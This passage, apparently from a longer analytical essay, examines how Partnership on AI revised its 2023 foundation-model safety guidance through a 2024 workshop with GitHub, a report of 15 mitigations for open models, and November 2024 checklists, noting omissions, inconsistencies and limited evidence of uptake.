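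The US government's 2024 consultation on open models was much easier to follow than PAI's because anyone can read the responses. PAI's July report links to several of them, including those from Meta, GitHub and Mozilla, so readers can trace some of its ideas to those responses. The report doesn't link to any comments on PAI's own draft, so readers can't trace any ideas to them.

### What PAI credits to the comments

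Partnership on AI (PAI) credits the comments with one large change, extending the guidance beyond model providers, particularly for open models. PAI explains in its November 2024 blog post, *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, that commenters had highlighted how responsibility spreads to other companies as models become easier to get and adapt.

In the October 2023 draft, PAI had already promised to explore how to share responsibility across the value chain, so the idea didn't start with the commenters. After its own comment period closed, PAI announced a workshop on open models in its submission to the government consultation, and explained the workshop's purpose without mentioning the comments. The comments may still have persuaded PAI to work on shared responsibility before the case examples it had also promised, but nobody can check this without seeing them.

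### The workshop with GitHub

PAI held the workshop on 11 April 2024 with GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. Experts from industry, academia and civil society discussed safeguards for state-of-the-art open models and who should be responsible for them. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) published the results on 11 July in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*.

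They thank 28 people for attending the workshop, reviewing the report or otherwise helping. Two of them, Anthony Barrett and Yolanda Lannquist, had been in the working group for the draft, as had Srikumar and Chmielinski. Others were new, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead author of the brief that had argued for openness while PAI was collecting comments. It's to PAI's credit that it involved someone who had argued for a different approach. But the people thanked may not have commented on the draft, so we can't tell from this list who the commenters were.

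GitHub had an interest in the outcome. In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub counts about 1.6 million repositories of AI-related work on its site and says policymakers often understand API access better than open collaboration. The July report asks hosting services like GitHub to do more, but it also warns that checking models before upload could turn a host into "a publisher rather than a neutral platform". This concern is reasonable, but it also favors hosts, and four of the 28 people worked at GitHub.

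### Fifteen measures for open models

The July report's map of the AI industry has nine kinds of actor, up from six in the draft's table. The additions are hosting services such as Hugging Face, model adapters (who retrain or modify a model for a particular purpose), distribution platforms such as app stores and social networks, and organisations that evaluate models or provide tools for managing them. One adapted model on the map is Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama for medicine.

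Srikumar and colleagues then describe 15 measures. Ten are meant to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Each measure has at least one primary actor, and some have others whose involvement "merits exploration". Only four kinds of actor get any of these roles:

| Actor | Measures as primary actor | Measures where a role "merits exploration" |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | 12 | 0 |
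| Application developers | 6 | 1 |
| Hosting services | 5 | 2 |
| Model adapters | 1 | 7 |

Providers therefore still have most of the responsibility. The three measures that don't involve them are moderating hosted models, adding safety measures for particular uses, and acting against users who break the rules. Adapters have the primary role in only one measure, even though retraining a model is one of the main ways to remove its safeguards. The report says this part of the industry may need closer attention from policymakers as it matures.

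Many of the measures, such as incident reporting and documentation for developers, come from the draft, but some are new or much more detailed. Providers should compare their training data with databases of known child sexual abuse material, remove any matches and report them. They should also keep images of children separate from adult sexual content in the training data, so that a model is less able to combine the two. Another measure is to put a digital "fingerprint" in a model's weights so that people can trace where a copy came from.

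The report's advice to hosting services depends on where the model runs. A host that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse directly. If users download the model, the host can't see what they do with it, so the report suggests that the host act on complaints and make harmful versions harder to find.

### Who could stop a fake intimate image?

The report's main example is intimate imagery made or shared without the subject's consent. The provider can screen the training data, and the provider and anyone who adapts the model can add content filters. Hosting services can act against models tailored to make such images. Application developers can add tools to detect the images and let users report them, and social networks can limit their spread.

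Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a colleague. If he uses an app built on an open image model, the app's developer can block his request. He might instead download the weights and retrain the model to remove its filters. He is then the adapter, so PAI's advice that adapters preserve a model's safeguards won't stop him. If he uploads his version to a hosting site, the site can delete it. But if he keeps it on his computer, the only remaining barriers are whatever the provider did before release and the social network where he posts the picture. None of the 15 measures gives social networks a role, although the report's own example relies on them.

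Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the options depend on the incident. They also distinguish deliberate misuse from reckless use, where someone causes harm through poor information or carelessness. Sharing responsibility is more promising for reckless use, because a small company that didn't think to put filters in its photo app may well follow good advice, while the man in the example won't.

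### Difficulties the report admits

The July report describes how limited some of its measures are. In 2024 there was no robust way to watermark AI-generated text, and users of an open model could run it without the watermarking step. Providers also have to decide what a filter should block before they know how other people will use the model. Outside audits need enough skilled auditors to be effective.

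Licences that ban harmful uses conflict with the open source norm of not restricting what people do with software, so they may push users towards models with fewer restrictions. A careful provider could then lose users without preventing any harm.

To make safeguards survive retraining, the report recommends research into "self-destructing" models, which would stop working if someone tried to remove their protections. It describes this research as still fairly early, although the draft had already included such safeguards in its minimum practices.

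Two other admissions are more damaging. The report assigns roles for 15 measures but lists "Which actors are best suited to implement particular mitigations" as an open question. And nine months after advising providers to wait for adequate safeguards, PAI acknowledged that risk thresholds that may weigh against open release "are not yet articulated".

### The November checklists

In November 2024 PAI published three checklists, each for one pairing of model type and release type. The draft had guidelines for eleven. PAI said it chose three that "warrant distinct governance approaches", but they don't include advanced models with restricted access, the category in which the draft would put GPT-4 or Claude when offered through an API.

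| Checklist | Headings in the draft | Headings in 2024 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, restricted access | 22 | 22 | Very little |
| Advanced, open access | 19 | 15 | Roles for other companies, but several guidelines gone |
| Frontier, closed development | 8 | 8 | A new description of the release type |

The checklist for open models is nearly identical to the July report's 15 measures. Partnership on AI says the comments led it to focus on the value chain, but doesn't explain why it left out other parts of the draft. The guidelines on data workers, human rights and environmental impacts are gone. Disclosure of synthetic content remains, and some of the advice on user feedback and outside inspection appears under other headings. Of the five guidelines that the draft applied to every pairing that had any, only internal evaluation still has a heading.

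The checklist most likely omits pay for data workers because the workshop was mainly about the misuse of open models and the subject didn't come up. The omission would be fine in a workshop report, but the checklist looks like the full guidance for open models, and a provider could complete every item without considering how much it pays the people who label its data. The website still has the original 19 guidelines for the same pairing, and PAI doesn't say how the two lists fit together.

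This checklist also drops the split between baseline and recommended practices. The draft's baseline for these models included publishing a licence that bans harmful uses, but the checklist only says that providers "can" publish one. The new text is more open about what might go wrong, but it's harder to tell what PAI thinks every provider should do.

### Closed models inside products

The change to closed development is more important than it looks in the table. In the draft, this category was for models still in development and testing. In November, PAI said it covered models that companies build directly into their products "without public release". PAI expected this practice, already common for recommender systems, to spread.

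Under the new description, a phone company could build its own frontier model into an assistant on millions of phones and still count as a closed developer. The checklist for closed models has no guidelines on monitoring, incident reporting or withdrawing a model. Leaving them out made sense when the category was for models the public couldn't use, but it makes much less sense for a product people use every day. PAI doesn't explain why such a product needs fewer guidelines than the same model behind an API.

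Some of the advice for closed models became stricter. Red-teaming by independent experts moved from a recommended practice to the baseline, and Partnership on AI (PAI) now advises developers to forecast a model's capabilities before building it. PAI gives no reason for these changes, and they may not have been deliberate. The wording matches the restricted-access checklist, and PAI recommends helping outside application developers measure their environmental impact, even though no outside developer can build on a closed model.

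The same checklist defines its release type as "Restricted API and Hosted Access", which is clearly copied from the other checklist. It also leaves out the pre-systems card. PAI may have omitted the card to correct misplaced text on the website, or by accident.

A small change in wording could affect which models count as frontier. The draft's test was whether "any" of four signs applied, but both frontier checklists say a model could qualify if it meets "at least some" of them. If "some" means more than one, an ordinary assistant would no longer count as frontier just because it can act in the world. PAI doesn't mention the change, and its website still says "any".

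The checklists also contain smaller errors. In the July report, hosting services had a secondary role in monitoring. The November checklist for open models gives them no monitoring role but lists them as both primary and secondary actors for incident reporting, so the entry was probably moved down a line by mistake. The restricted-access checklist, which Partnership on AI otherwise kept close to the draft, refers providers to "guidance 19" in a list without numbers.

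### Policy use and later work

PAI wanted governments, as well as companies, to use the guidance. In its 2024 submission to the US government, it asked officials to use voluntary frameworks like its own as a first benchmark for later policy, and to encourage providers to adopt them. PAI aimed its November blog post at the European Union, whose AI Office was then drafting a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. It advised the drafters to expect revisions, tailor the rules to the type of model and release, and cover companies other than providers.

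PAI used its own guidance to support all three suggestions. It described how it had consulted people and organised the text, but gave no example of a company that had followed the guidance or of the results. Neither document shows that officials in the US or Europe adopted any of PAI's advice.

PAI's own record doesn't fit its advice about revisions very well. In August 2026, its *Workstream* page for the guidance listed six items, the latest from 26 November 2024, and none of the titles announced a revision in 2025 or 2026. In the November post, PAI said it would focus next on AI agents, which may explain why work on the guidance slowed.

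The yearly case examples don't appear on the list either. The closest item, judging by its title, is a November 2024 post about a workshop on AI safety in practice with MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. In July 2026, the guidance's website still read "We'll bring together a collaborative group" to apply the framework, almost three years after PAI first promised to do so. PAI made progress on sharing responsibility, but only for open models.

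A later PAI report, Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, has some evidence on what providers were doing. Pratt and Tanjaya held discussions with experts and reviewed how organisations record the effects of models after release. They looked at several of the practices in the 2023 guidance, including incident reporting and user feedback, but didn't test the guidance itself. They found that providers collected some information about the impacts of their models but generally didn't share it. One exception was Anthropic, which had published reports on how people use Claude. There was little evidence that anyone tracked and shared how people used open models.

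Pratt and Tanjaya attribute this partly to the lack of agreed responsibilities, which lets organisations blame one another. The draft's baseline practices also contribute. Even for a frontier model behind an API, the baseline practice on transparency reports is only to join efforts to develop standards for them. Publishing a report is a recommended practice, so a provider could meet the baseline without telling the public anything about how people use its model.
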